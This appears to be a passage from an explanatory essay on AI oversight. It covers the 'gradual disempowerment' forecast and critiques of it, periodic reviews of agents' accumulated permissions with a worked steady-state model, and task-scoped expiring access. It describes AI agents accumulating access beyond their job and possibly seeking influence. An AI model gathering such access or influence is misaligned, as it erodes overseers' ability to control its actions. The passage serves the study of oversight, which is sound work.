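In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity as a whole could lose control in a similar way, without any AI system trying to take it. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them, as companies depend on workers and governments depend on taxpayers. If AI systems become better and cheaper at most kinds of work, organisations that use them will outcompete those that keep people. People will earn less from work and make fewer decisions,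 and institutions will have less reason to serve people. Losses in one area could speed up losses in another. For example, a government that depends less on its citizens' work might do less to protect their place in the economy.

A reviewer could correctly approve every step by which AI systems gradually gain influence. A firm that replaces its accountants with a cheaper, more accurate AI system makes a reasonable decision, and so does a competitor that does the same. Any harm would come from the combined effect of many such decisions.

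The argument is a forecast, and critics doubt several of its steps. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, Tom Davidson objects that people would still own the companies and machines even if nobody earned wages. The owners would receive the income, and governments could tax it. Davidson thinks this might concentrate power in a few hands, but he sees little reason why those few would lose it too, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they did not pursue what people wanted from them. He argues that a small number of leaders with truthful AI advisers should be able to see the danger and agree to avoid it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

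Ownership may be less secure than this suggests, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Formal power can also outlast real power. British governments still act in the king's name, although the king decides almost nothing. But British history is a poor example of power being lost unnoticed, since Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and Parliament later replaced James II.

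Davidson also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. On this view, less human involvement is not harmful in itself, and a reviewer would have to judge whether the decisions still serve people. That is much harder to measure than how many decisions people make.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would organise against it. Past technologies provoked conflict, and societies changed course as a result. Davidson similarly expects that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond.

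Both objections depend on people noticing the trend before it becomes too hard to reverse. Jedlička's historical comparisons make it plausible that people would notice large changes, such as mass unemployment, but give less reason to expect them to notice changes that users like. The ratings of Claude conversations suggest that users will like some of the changes.

### Reviews of accumulated access

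A reviewer who cannot judge the steps one at a time can still check their combined effect. To review access, they can list everything an agent can currently do, compare the list with its present job, and remove any access the job doesn't require. Many organisations already review their employees' access this way periodically.

Such reviews would find many unneeded permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. Because nearly every account has excess access, it is almost useless as a sign of influence-seeking. But a reviewer can remove an unneeded permission without deciding why the agent has it, just as the FBI could have withdrawn Hanssen's access without proving that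 he was a spy.

The effect of permission reviews depends on how often they happen and how thorough they are. Suppose an agent gains *r* unneeded permissions a week, and a review every *T* weeks removes a share *c* of those it holds. The number held just before each review eventually settles at *rT*/*c*. The table assumes *r* = 2.

| Time between reviews | Share removed | Unneeded permissions just before a review |
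|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 80% | about 33 |
| 13 weeks | 40% | 65 |
| 1 week | 40% | 5 |

Without any review, the agent would hold 104 permissions after a year. A careless weekly review does better in this calculation than a careful quarterly one, but only because each permission is given the same chance of removal at every review. A permission that the reviewer finds a reason to keep each time would never be removed. Reviewers might also start doing weekly reviews as automatically as they answer approval prompts.

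Permissions that expire would avoid some of this work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying an agent's permissions to its current task instead of to the agent itself, and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more. An agent mistakenly given an administrator role for a billing task would lose it when the task ended, even if nobody noticed the error. It could still do damage in the meantime, and somebody would have to approve each request for additional permissions.

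A list of an agent's permissions does not show the influence that people hand over to it. A company could count how often its managers overrule the agent, but a falling number might mean either that the managers had stopped thinking critically or that the agent had improved. The company would learn more by having staff make some decisions without seeing the agent's advice. Comparing their decisions with that advice would show where the two differ and whether the staff can still do the job.
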